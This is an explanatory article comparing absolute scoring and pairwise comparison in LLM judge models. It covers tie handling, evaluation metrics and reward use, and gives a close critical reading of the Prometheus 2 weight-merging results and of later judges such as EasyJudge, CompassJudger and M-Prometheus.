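# Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison in judge models that write feedback

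## Two ways for a judge model to give a verdict

A judge model is a language model that assesses the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, pick the best of several drafts, and provide a training signal for another model. A judge can give its verdict in two ways. In absolute scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a score. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many judges also write a short assessment, called feedback, before giving a verdict.

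Open-ended questions created the need for judges, because a simple program can mark a multiple-choice test but not a travel blog post about Hawaii. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that use other words. People can judge these answers, but they are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used strong language models instead. They found that GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

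Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, objected to relying on GPT-4 as a judge because it is proprietary. Outsiders can't inspect it, and its owner can change it at any time, so a result may not repeat a few months later. It was also expensive. By their estimate, judging four models in four sizes on 1,000 test items could cost over $2,000. They instead trained an open judge with 13 billion parameters on 100,000 answers with feedback and scores that GPT-4 had written. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, report that developers often prefer trained judges because a small one can match a larger prompted model and resists common biases better. They also found that judges trained on the answers of older models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones.

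Feedback has to come before the score to shape it rather than just justify it, because a language model produces text from left to right and each word depends on the words before it. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, in both orders of presentation. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to 6 when they prompted it to reason through the problem before grading, and to 3 when they included a reference solution in the prompt. The sample is small, and reasoning first doesn't help with everything. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports fewer cases of extreme position bias (a tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt) when judges skipped the reasoning. Feedback also lets a person see what the judge objected to.

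### What goes in and what comes out

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, which introduced an open judge for both formats, give a compact definition of each. Absolute scoring, which papers also call direct assessment or pointwise evaluation, is a function

$$(i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \quad s \in \{1, 2, 3, 4, 5\}$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $r$ is the answer to judge, and $e$ is the rubric, which describes the criterion and what an answer must do to earn each score. The input $a$ is a reference answer that would deserve a 5. It helps the judge but isn't required. The judge returns feedback $v$ and a score $s$.

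Pairwise comparison, also called pairwise ranking, takes two answers:

$$(i, r_m, r_n, a, e) \mapsto (v_{mn}, c), \quad c \in \{m, n\}$$

In pairwise comparison, the rubric contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe. The feedback describes what the two answers have in common and where they differ on the criterion, and the verdict $c$ indicates which is better.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale from 1 to 7 for absolute scoring. In pairwise comparison, its judge can declare a tie, which Prometheus 2 cannot do.

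An invented example illustrates both formats. The prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and the criterion is whether the explanation is correct and a child can follow it. The rubric gives a 5 to a correct answer that a child could follow throughout, a 4 to a correct answer with one spot where a child might stumble, and a 1 to a wrong answer. Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more than other colours, but one sentence is too long. Answer B gives the same explanation but uses the word "wavelength" without defining it. Answer C wrongly says that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

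| The judge reads | Feedback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Right cause, simple words, one overlong sentence | 4 |
| B | Right cause, but a child won't know "wavelength" | 4 |
| C | Wrong cause | 1 |
| A and B | Both give the right cause; a long sentence is a smaller obstacle than an unknown word | A |
| A and C | Only A gives the right cause | A |
| B and C | Only B gives the right cause | B |

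The scores don't show the small difference between A and B, and the choices don't show how much worse C is than B. The verdict "B is better" looks the same as "A is better", even though C is false. Zheng and colleagues had already warned that a judge that grades single answers may miss subtle differences, and that its scores may shift if the judge model changes. Kim and colleagues, in the first *Prometheus* paper, considered scoring harder because the judge has no second answer to compare against, but also more practical because the user doesn't have to supply one. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring matters most where the absolute quality of an answer matters, as in grading students' work against a rubric.

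### From scores to choices, and from choices to a ranking

A judge model can easily turn scores into a choice by scoring two answers separately and picking the one with the higher score. Answer A beats answer C by 4 to 1, but A and B tie.

Ties are common in absolute scoring. A judge that scored at random on a five-point scale would tie at least one pair in five, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, which raises the rate. A longer scale helps less than one would expect. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values and tied 66.5% of the pairs of similar answers. Ties can lead to a worse choice when somebody has to pick a winner. Landesberg gives an example in which four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the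 winner is picked at random, and the expected quality drops from 0.90 to about 0.74.

One way to break ties is to use the probabilities a judge model assigns to every possible score before it prints one. Tripathi and colleagues average the scores, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the judge assigns 70% to a 4 and 30% to a 5 for answer A, and 80% to a 4 and 20% to a 3 for answer B. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.3 and 3.8. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which are often unavailable for proprietary models. Researchers must still decide whether to count any remaining ties as errors or as half-right, and that decision alone can change the measured accuracy of a scoring judge.

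A tie may also be the right verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) uses the term "pairwise–pointwise gap" for cases where a judge's choices look decisive but its average scores for the two answers barely differ. The comparison may have revealed a real difference that the scale was too coarse to register, as with A and B. Or the answers may not differ in any way that matters, and the judge may have based its choice on something trivial because the prompt required one. Much of the disagreement about the two formats is about how often each of these happens.

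Choices become a ranking if the judge compares every pair and someone counts the wins: two for A, one for B, none for C. (The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of answers, so this gets costly.) A more refined method also uses how often one answer beats another. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes Elo ratings, known from chess, as a way to estimate hidden quality from the outcomes of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model does the same job. It gives each answer a strength $\theta$ and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability:

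$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If A's strength exceeds B's by 1, A should win with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Equal strengths give 50%. The same formula can be used to estimate strengths from results. If A wins three comparisons out of four, the best estimate of the difference in strength is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. With many answers, a program searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed wins most probable.

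The Bradley–Terry model needs mixed results to estimate strengths. In the sky example, A never loses, so the search would keep increasing A's strength forever. The model's units also aren't rubric points, so an answer scored 4 won't necessarily beat one scored 3 in 73% of comparisons. Finally, the formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding ten to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so a ranking of three terrible answers looks the same as a ranking of three excellent ones.

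### Measuring a judge

The usual measure of a scoring judge is the correlation between its scores and those of human raters. Pearson's correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a judge that gives every answer exactly one point less than people do still has a correlation of 1. The usual measure of a comparing judge is accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which it picks the answer that people preferred. Random guessing gives 50%, and 100% isn't a realistic target because people disagree with each other.

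We can't tell which of two judges is better by comparing one's correlation of 0.6 with the other's accuracy of 75%, because the two measures can disagree completely. Suppose an easy prompt and a hard prompt have two answers each, and people score the easy prompt's answers 5 and 4 and the hard prompt's answers 2 and 1. One judge scores the same answers 4 and 5, then 1 and 2. It picks the wrong winner for both prompts, so its accuracy is zero, but its correlation with the human scores is 0.8 because it scored the easy prompt's answers higher overall. Another judge scores the answers 2 and 1, then 5 and 4. Its accuracy is 100%, but its correlation is −0.8.

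Landesberg found a milder version of this in real data, using 5,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 once Landesberg removed the differences between prompts. Picking the top-scored answer achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that perfect selection would have achieved. A fair comparison of the two formats requires converting the scores into choices and evaluating both formats on the same pairs.

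A judge that always picks the first answer still gets 50% ordinary accuracy if the answers are in random order. Position-consistent accuracy corrects for this by showing the judge each pair in both orders and giving credit only if it picks the right answer both times. Always picking the first answer then scores zero and random guessing scores 25%, so these figures shouldn't be compared with ordinary accuracies either. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Llama 3 8B's verdicts failed to match in 76% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's in 25%. Zheng and colleagues suggest the cautious approach of declaring a win only when the verdicts from both orders agree and calling everything else a tie.

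Transitivity can be tested with three or more answers. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B broke this rule in 10.8% of samples from one dataset, and the 70B version in 7.6%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the verdicts can't be turned into a ranking. Each answer has one win, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength. Feng and colleagues measure inconsistency as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a ranking without contradictions, with ties allowed. This needs no human labels, which they see as an advantage because human labels are inconsistent too.

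A scoring judge passes both tests automatically, provided it scores each answer once. It receives one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap, and its scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such a judge consistent by design. This consistency is an advantage, but it is little evidence of quality, since a judge that gave every answer a 3 would also pass. A scoring judge can also give the same answer a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, an inconsistency that neither test detects.

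### The verdict as a reward

A verdict becomes a reward signal when a developer uses it to train the model that wrote the answers: the verdict turns into a number, and training makes answers with high numbers more likely. A score is already a number, while a choice has to become one, for instance through a count of wins. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has the model write a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. As *MDP-GRPO* (2026) sets out, it subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that end up above zero become more likely and answers below zero less likely. In the sky example the scores 4, 4 and 1 become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, so training encourages A and B equally. The win counts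 2, 1 and 0 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so it encourages only A. If every answer in the group gets the same score, every result is zero, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out, and the group carries no information about which answer to favour. (Whitehouse and colleagues also use GRPO, but to train the judge itself.)

The choice between absolute scoring and pairwise comparison depends on three questions. Which format is more reliable, meaning that its verdicts agree with human judgement and stay the same when the judge repeats the task? Which better resists bias, such as favouring a wrong answer because it sounds confident? And which gives a more useful reward, so that a model trained on the verdicts improves at the task itself?

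## Prometheus 2: merging a scoring judge with a comparing judge

A developer who needs both scores and pairwise comparisons can train two judges, but then has to store and run both. Most early open judges worked in only one format. *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment* introduced an exception in 2023, a 13-billion-parameter judge called Auto-J. It could score a single answer or compare two, and it wrote a critique either way. Kim and colleagues classify it as jointly trained, meaning that one model learned from data in both formats together. In their tests, it was much better at comparing than at scoring. It agreed with people on 69% of pairs from MT Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, but its scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.35 to 0.43 on three benchmarks.

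Kim and colleagues released Prometheus 2 in May 2024. They trained a scoring judge and a comparing judge separately, then merged the weights of the two into a single model. They report that the merged judge outperformed both a jointly trained judge and the two specialists it was made from.

### Two datasets from one set of answers

The scoring data was the Feedback Collection, the 100,000 scored answers that had already been used to train the first Prometheus. They cover 20,000 instructions and 1,000 criteria, and each instruction has five answers, one for each score from 1 to 5.

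Kim and colleagues built the comparison data, the Preference Collection, from the same answers. Each instruction has five answers, which form ten pairs, so the 20,000 instructions give 200,000 pairs. The existing scores determine the winner of each pair, so an answer that scored 4 beats one that scored 2. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two answers in each pair. Answer A wins in half of the pairs and answer B in the other half, so that the judge doesn't learn to prefer one letter.

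Five annotators checked a sample of 200 pairs and found that the new feedback fitted the verdict in 99.5% of cases and the criterion in 98.5%. They also compared it with the two answers' existing feedback pasted together. They preferred the new feedback 88% of the time, so having GPT-4 look at both answers at once improved the feedback.

When choices are derived from scores, one wrong score can produce several wrong choices, because each answer appears in four pairs. In four of the ten pairs for each instruction, the scores differ by only one point, so a small scoring error can reverse the label or make it unclear. The comparing judge's training data also contains no ties, since the five answers all have different scores.

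The shared source makes the experiment cleaner, because both judges learn from the same instructions, answers, criteria and reference answers, and from one standard of quality. The main differences are the task, the feedback and the number of items. But the comparing judge's labels contain only information that was already in the scores, whereas people who compare two answers usually read both and give a direct preference.

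### From two sets of weights to one

Kim and colleagues started with two copies of the same base model, using Mistral-7B-Instruct for the small judge and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for the large one. They trained one copy on the Feedback Collection and the other on the Preference Collection, with one pass through each dataset.

This gives two models with the same parameters in the same places but with slightly different values. Call the scoring judge's values $\theta_d$ (for direct assessment) and the comparing judge's $\theta_p$ (for pairwise ranking). Linear merging takes a weighted average of each parameter:

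$$\theta_{final} = \alpha\,\theta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_p$$

The mixing weight $\alpha$ is the scoring judge's share in the weighted average of the two judges' parameters. Suppose each model had only two parameters, with values (0.8, 0.2) in the scoring judge and (0.4, 0.6) in the comparing judge. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the merged judge has (0.6, 0.4). With $\alpha = 0.3$, it has (0.52, 0.48), which is closer to the comparing judge. The merged judge needs no further training and takes no more compute to run than either original judge. The prompt specifies which format to use.

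Averaging the two judges' parameters can work because both judges started as the same model and fine-tuning usually changes the parameters only a little. Averaging two unrelated language models would normally produce a model that outputs nonsense.

DARE-Linear, the method that Kim and colleagues used for the large judge, works with those small movements instead of the full values. For each judge, subtract the base model's parameters $\theta_{init}$ from the trained ones to get the changes $\delta$. Then drop a random share $p$ of the changes by setting them to zero, and rescale the rest by dividing them by $1-p$. Finally, add the two judges' remaining changes to the base model:

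$$\tilde\delta = \frac{m \odot \delta}{1-p}, \qquad \theta_{final} = \theta_{init} + \alpha\,\tilde\delta_d + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\delta_p$$

Here $m$ is a random string of zeros and ones that sets which changes are kept. In the two-parameter example, suppose the base model is (0.5, 0.5). The scoring judge's changes are then (+0.3, −0.3) and the comparing judge's are (−0.1, +0.1). Suppose half of these are dropped, the second change of the scoring judge and the first of the comparing judge. Rescaling doubles the remaining changes, giving (+0.6, 0) and (0, +0.2). With equal weights of 0.5, the merged judge is (0.8, 0.6).

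The result depends heavily on chance when there are only two parameters. Across billions of parameters, rescaling keeps the average change about the same, and randomly dropping changes makes the two judges' changes overlap less often. The method assumes that many of the changes are redundant, so a model can lose some of them at random without losing the skill.

Kim and colleagues tried six merging methods on the 7B model. DARE-Linear had the best average correlation on four scoring benchmarks, at 0.660. DARE-TIES reached 0.655, linear merging 0.652, and SLERP, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, 0.649. TIES, which trims changes and resolves conflicts where the two judges moved a parameter in opposite directions, reached 0.614, and task arithmetic reached 0.582. Average comparison accuracy varied little, from 77.44% for SLERP to 78.93% for task arithmetic.

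The task arithmetic result is odd. This method is supposed to add each judge's changes to the base model, and the paper gives it as

$$\theta_{final} = \theta_{init} + \alpha(\theta_d - \theta_{init}) + (1-\alpha)(\theta_p - \theta_{init})$$

The $\theta_{init}$ terms cancel, which leaves the formula for linear merging. Yet the two methods got different scores, and Kim and colleagues report that the task arithmetic judge often gave invalid verdicts, such as a number when the prompt asked for a choice. The experiment must have used weights that the formula doesn't show.

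A smaller problem is that the overall ranking of the methods averages comparison accuracy with only one of the four scoring benchmarks, Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source as the training data. DARE-Linear still ranks first when all four are included, so the choice of method doesn't change.

### What merging gained

Kim and colleagues compared merging with joint training on six benchmarks. Three test scoring: Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, with 320 answers each, and FLASK, with 2,000. For these, the table shows the average correlation with GPT-4's scores. The other three test comparison: HHH Alignment (221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), MT Bench Human Judgment and Auto-J Eval. For these, it shows average accuracy against human verdicts, excluding pairs that people called ties.

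| Training | 7B scoring | 7B comparison | 8x7B scoring | 8x7B comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring data only | 0.539 | 64.82% | 0.625 | 64.40% |
| Comparison data only | – | 72.61% | – | 75.36% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Linear merging | 0.610 | 73.26% | – | – |
| DARE-Linear merging | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Merging has the best average in every column. It improves scoring by a large margin for both models. It improves comparison by almost four points for the 8x7B model but by less than one point for the 7B model.

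Kim and colleagues describe the joint training result as negative transfer, meaning that learning one task made the model worse at the other. This fits the scoring averages but not the comparison results. Adding comparison data to the scoring data lowered the 7B judge's average scoring correlation from 0.539 to 0.485 and the 8x7B judge's from 0.625 to 0.595. At comparing responses, the jointly trained 7B judge was slightly better than the specialist, and the 8x7B judge was worse by a negligible 0.07 points.

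Even for scoring, joint training did most of its harm on MT Bench, where it lowered both models' correlation with GPT-4's scores by more than 0.10. On Vicuna Bench, both jointly trained judges did slightly better than the scoring specialists. On FLASK, the 7B judge got worse and the 8x7B judge got slightly better. The 8x7B judge's entire loss therefore comes from MT Bench, which has 320 answers. For the 7B model, joint training was still much better than no training, which gave a correlation of 0.417.

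Merging helped only when the two models had learned different formats. Averaging several models often cancels out some of their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues tested whether this alone could explain the gain. They trained 7B judges on the same format with different random seeds and merged those. Two merged scoring judges averaged 0.517, worse than the 0.539 of one alone, and two merged comparing judges got 72.21%, against 72.61% for one.

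They also varied the mixing weight. Scoring was best at $\alpha = 0.5$, an equal mix. Comparison was best at $\alpha = 0.3$, so with 70% of the comparing judge. From this they infer that both kinds of data help each other, but that learning to compare helps scoring more than learning to score helps comparison. The 7B averages point the same way: the scoring judge gained a lot from the merger and the comparing judge very little. (An optimum at 0.5 doesn't by itself show that the two contribute equally, though, because a parameter's share in an average isn't a measure of how much it matters.)

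Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reason for the gain is unclear, but they tentatively attribute it to positive transfer from combining the two formats. This seems plausible, since a judge that has learned to spot what separates two similar answers may notice the same details when it scores one alone.

But joint training also combines the two formats, using the same data, and it didn't produce the same gain, so something about training the judges separately must matter too. Perhaps scoring and comparison items push the same parameters in different directions during joint training, while merging combines the judges only after each has finished training. The experiments don't test this.

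### How well the claim holds up

The evidence is strongest for the claim that merging improved scoring. For the 7B model, merging leads joint training by at least 0.125, and the lead doesn't depend on one benchmark. Without FLASK, the average over the other two benchmarks is about 0.59 for linear merging, 0.55 for the scoring specialist and 0.50 for joint training. The order is the same for the 8x7B model.

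The 7B comparison result is too small to support a claim, since linear merging beat joint training by only 0.2 percentage points on average. On HHH Alignment, linear merging lost by 78.73% to 80.09%. That is a difference of three pairs out of 221, and one standard error with so few pairs is almost three points. DARE-Linear scored lower still on that benchmark, at 74.66%, but made up for it on the other two. Merging also lost to the scoring specialist on MT Bench, where linear merging reached 0.543 and the specialist 0.561, a gap well within the noise for 320 answers. The 8x7B judge beat the alternatives on all six benchmarks, although its lead on MT Bench scoring was only 0.001.

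The benchmarks for the two formats also differed, which complicates the result. The scoring benchmarks in this experiment used GPT-4's scores as the standard and gave the judge a reference answer, while the comparison benchmarks used human verdicts and gave no reference answer. Joint training hurt performance on the scoring benchmarks but did almost no harm on the comparison benchmarks. That difference may come from the formats themselves, but it may also reflect how closely each judge imitates GPT-4, which wrote the feedback that both judges learned from.

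On FLASK, the merged judge's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.54 for the 7B version and 0.555 for the 8x7B version. The best correlation for the first Prometheus was 0.449, and GPT-4 reached 0.679. The merged judge therefore agreed with people more closely than the first Prometheus did, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from merging and how much from a newer base model.

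The judge also depended heavily on its reference answer. Without one, the 7B version's correlation with human scores on FLASK fell from 0.545 to 0.425, and the 8x7B version's from 0.555 to 0.411. GPT-4's fell by only 0.063. Every item in both training datasets has a reference answer, so training did little to teach the judge to work without one. On open-ended questions, which often have no reference answer, its correlation with human scores will probably be closer to the lower figures.

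The test may also have favored merging. Kim and colleagues tried six ways of merging and several mixing weights, but they report joint training on only one mix of data, with two comparison items for every scoring item. If the larger share of comparison data weakened scoring, a different ratio might have recovered some of the loss.

The reported figures are not entirely consistent. Kim and colleagues name linear merging as the best recipe for Mistral-7B in the main text and list it in the training settings, but in an appendix they write that they used DARE-Linear for the 7B judge. Versions of the paper also report different headline scores, and the two 7B merging rows in the table above reflect this. In the version with the DARE-Linear scores, the 7B judge's correlation with GPT-4 on FLASK is 0.617 in one table and 0.659 in others. The average of 0.624 uses the higher figure; with the lower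 one it would be 0.610. FLASK figures for the untrained Mistral model also differ between tables, at 0.448 and 0.480. These discrepancies are far too small to close the gap to joint training, but they are a reason not to interpret differences in the third decimal place.

### Whether later judges kept merging

A few months later, Li and Sun (2024) used the same approach in *EasyJudge*. They wanted a judge that would run on an ordinary computer, so they started from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 and used much less data. One copy learned scoring from 10,000 items and another learned comparison from 5,000, with GPT-4 supplying the verdicts and reasons for both. They merged the two copies with DARE, then stored the parameters at lower precision to save memory. During training, they randomly swapped the order of answers to reduce position bias. They also randomly left out reference answers, which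 addresses the dependence on them that Prometheus 2 showed.

EasyJudge reached 71.83% accuracy on one comparison test, against 71.47% for Auto-J, and a correlation of 0.679 on a scoring test, where the next best judge had 0.610. These results show that others could use the method to get a competitive judge. They provide little evidence about whether merging was the reason, because Li and Sun give no results for a jointly trained version. Li and Sun also describe the comparison test as testing "the pairwise model" and the scoring test as testing "the pointwise model", so the figures may be for the two judges before they were merged.

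Other developers went back to training one model on all the data together. In *CompassJudger-1*, Cao, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on about 900,000 items, including scores, choices, critiques and general instructions. They wanted it to follow whatever format a benchmark required, and worried that training on a few fixed formats would make it rigid.

The main difficulty for Cao and colleagues was deciding how much of the training data should be pairs with a label but no feedback, the kind that developers use to train reward models. Most of the public data was of this kind. They varied its share in the training of a 7B judge and tested the judge on RewardBench, which only tests choices between responses, and on their own JudgerBench, which also tests critiques and required formats. When the share rose from 66% to 83%, the RewardBench score rose slightly, from 0.831 to 0.834, but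 the JudgerBench score fell from 0.697 to 0.438. They saw the judge's outputs shrink to something like those of a reward model, and settled on a share between 50% and 70%.

This is only indirectly relevant to the Prometheus 2 result, because the comparison items in Prometheus 2 all had written feedback. But it does show that the outcome of joint training can depend strongly on proportions, so a single mix, such as the one Kim and colleagues tried, is weak evidence of how good joint training can get. JudgerBench can't settle this question for scoring, because only one of the four datasets in its format-testing half uses scores, and the other half consists entirely of pairs.

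*Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes a judge that learned scoring, comparison and yes-or-no classification in one training run. Its developers started from Llama 3.1 8B and combined 16 public datasets totalling 577,000 items. For each item, another model wrote one critique arguing for the correct verdict and one arguing for a wrong verdict. The wrong verdict was the other answer in comparison tasks and a score some distance from the right one in scoring tasks. The developers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the good critique more likely and the bad one less likely, with an extra term that rewarded the good critique on its own. In 30% of the training pairs, the judge saw verdicts without critiques.

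The resulting judge outperformed the untrained Llama model in both formats. Averaging the published figures gives a correlation of 0.648 on three scoring benchmarks, up from 0.468, and an accuracy of 77.5% on six comparison benchmarks, up from 68.8%. So joint training doesn't have to sacrifice one format for the other, at least compared with no training. The developers didn't train a scoring specialist, so whether one would have done better remains open.

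In the same table, Prometheus 2 7B is far behind, at 0.477 for scoring and 64.6% for comparison. Much of that gap comes from the newer base model rather than joint training, since the untrained Llama model was already about level with Prometheus 2 on scoring and ahead of it on comparison. The developers also took the Prometheus 2 figures from earlier publications. In those figures, its MT Bench correlation is 0.460, against at least 0.543 in Kim and colleagues' own tests, which suggests that the test conditions differed.

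Selene Mini's developers concluded from more than 100 user interviews that people prefer scores in practice, because scores can express degree, such as the severity of a hallucination (a made-up claim) on a scale from 0 to 2. They found comparison useful for benchmarks and training but rare in industry. A judge like Auto-J, which is excellent at comparing but mediocre at scoring, would suit these users poorly.

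*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a family of judges for many languages, is the closest thing to a second test of merging. Two of its authors had also worked on Prometheus 2. The team extended both Prometheus 2 datasets to five more languages and included a reference answer in only half of the new scoring items, so that the judge would learn to work with and without one.

Before choosing a base model, they trained four candidates on the original Prometheus 2 data. For these tests they trained on both formats together instead of merging, "for simplicity". One of the candidates was Mistral-7B, the base of Prometheus 2 7B, so their results allow a rough comparison between a jointly trained and a merged judge with the same base and the same data:

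| Measure | Mistral, joint training | Prometheus 2 7B, merged | Qwen2.5-7B, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (English pairs) | 70.8% | 72.1% | 77.7% |
| M-RewardBench (translated pairs) | 64.5% | 67.3% | 78.2% |
| MM-Eval (multilingual pairs) | 54.3% | 60.9% | 64.6% |
| Literary translation (correlation of rankings) | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.284 |
| Picking the best of 30 answers by score (win rate) | 61.8% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

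The merged judge does better than the jointly trained Mistral on all five measures. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but unlike their experiment, it shows a lead in pairwise comparison for the 7B model as well. It isn't a controlled test, though. Pombal and colleagues list a learning rate of one millionth for their models, a tenth of the rate used for Prometheus 2, which alone could explain some of the difference.

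The last column matters more to a developer. Replacing Mistral with Qwen2.5, while keeping joint training, raised accuracy on M-RewardBench by almost 14 points, whereas merging added less than 3. The last measure was the only one on which the base model made no real difference. Pombal and colleagues conclude that the base model is a main driver of a judge's performance, and anyone with limited time would do better to look for a stronger base model than to refine the merging.

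With a strong base model, training did little for choices between pairs but made scores much more useful. Qwen2.5-7B got 78.2% on RewardBench before judge training and 76.8% afterwards, as M-Prometheus 7B. On literary translation, where the judge has to score each text, its correlation with human rankings rose from 0.18 to 0.44. Pombal and colleagues also used the judges' scores to pick the best of 30 answers. The untrained model's picks had an expected win rate of 55.9% against the original answers, compared with 66.4% for M-Prometheus. Some of these gains came from the multilingual and translation data, but even joint training on the English Prometheus 2 data raised the Qwen model's translation correlation to 0.28 and its win rate to 61.4%.

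In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) also trained one model on mixed data, but they focused on the comparison format. They treated a verdict as a choice between two options with a known right answer. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote several assessments of each pair of answers, covering what the user wanted and each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues discarded every assessment that reached the wrong verdict and trained the judge on the rest.

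They also add a penalty at the exact position where the judge prints its verdict. If $P(\text{right})$ and $P(\text{wrong})$ are the probabilities of the two verdicts there, the penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma - \log P(\text{right}) + \log P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

The penalty falls to zero once the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by a set margin $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$, a judge that assigns 60% probability to the right verdict and 40% to the wrong one still gets a penalty of about 0.59, while a judge at 75% and 25% gets none. Ordinary training treats the verdict as one word among hundreds in the feedback, and the penalty gives it extra weight.

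The 7B version averaged 72.1% on four benchmarks, against 57.3% for Qwen2.5-7B without judge training and 55.7% for the first CompassJudger of that size. It scored about the same as general models many times larger, such as DeepSeek-V3. These benchmarks measure whether a judge picks the better answer, so they don't show whether its scoring improved too. Choices suit this kind of training because each one is either right or wrong. With scores, a developer has to decide how much to penalise a small error, such as a 4 where the label is 5.

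Among these later judges, only EasyJudge clearly kept the merger. Most of the others didn't test merging, and none found it worse. Joint training is easier to extend because adding a format or language only requires adding data, while merging requires a separate training run for each part and a choice of mixing weights. For someone with one fixed base model and good data in both formats, the evidence still favors merging, especially for scoring.

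## The same judge on the same pairs: accuracy and consistency in each format

A judge that can both score and compare allows a direct test of the two formats. In an appendix to *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues tested several judges twice on three sets of human-labelled answer pairs. The first time, the judge scored each answer alone, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice. The second time, it read both answers and picked one. The Prometheus 2 judges wrote feedback before every verdict. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the answer that people preferred, excluding pairs that people called ties.

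| Judge | HHH Alignment, scoring | HHH Alignment, comparison | MT Bench, scoring | MT Bench, comparison | Auto-J Eval, scoring | Auto-J Eval, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 7B | 74.21 | 74.66 | 63.24 | 70.78 | 68.11 | 75.07 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 81.45 | 85.52 | 61.67 | 71.96 | 66.54 | 79.98 |
| Auto-J | 46.61 | 75.57 | 48.14 | 69.12 | 47.40 | 76.64 |
| GPT-4 | 83.71 | 90.95 | 68.04 | 79.90 | 54.27 | 83.12 |

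Every judge was more accurate with pairwise comparison than with absolute scoring on every benchmark, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was equivalent to one pair out of 221 for the 7B judge on HHH Alignment and almost 29 points for GPT-4 on Auto-J Eval. Kim and colleagues take the smaller gaps of their own judges as a sign of robustness.

Some of the scoring results look implausibly low. Auto-J's accuracy is below 50% on all three benchmarks, which is worse than choosing at random. When scoring, GPT-4 is 14 points behind the 7B judge on Auto-J Eval, although it is clearly better at comparing the same pairs. This is probably because Kim and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the preferred answer gets the higher score, so equal scores count as errors.

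### How ties change the result

Suppose a judge scores ten pairs. Three of them tie, and it gets six of the other seven right. The same judge then compares all ten pairs, making the same choices on the seven and getting two of the three tied pairs right.

| How ties count | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| As errors | 6 of 10 (60%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| As half right | 7.5 of 10 (75%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
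| Left out | 6 of 7 (86%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Giving ties half credit is the fairest of these rules when someone has to pick a winner, because breaking a tie at random is right half the time. Under that rule, comparison still leads by five points in the example. This lead is real because it comes from pairs where the judge could detect a difference that its scores didn't show. The other 15 points of the original gap come from how ties were counted.

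Kim and colleagues don't give the number of ties, but we can calculate how many would explain the whole gap between the two formats. Suppose the 8x7B judge is as accurate when its two scores differ as it is when it compares responses directly. Ties on 5% of HHH Alignment pairs, 14% of MT Bench pairs and 17% of Auto-J Eval pairs would then be enough. For GPT-4, the same calculation requires ties on 35% of Auto-J Eval pairs. These rates are plausible for a five-point scale. If ties earned half credit, the 8x7B judge's accuracy on Auto-J Eval would be about 75% by scoring, against 80% by comparison.

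Counting ties as errors can reward noise. A judge that reliably gives two similar answers a 4 each gets no credit, while a judge whose scores vary at random will separate some of those pairs and get about half of the separated ones right. This may partly explain why GPT-4 did so badly.

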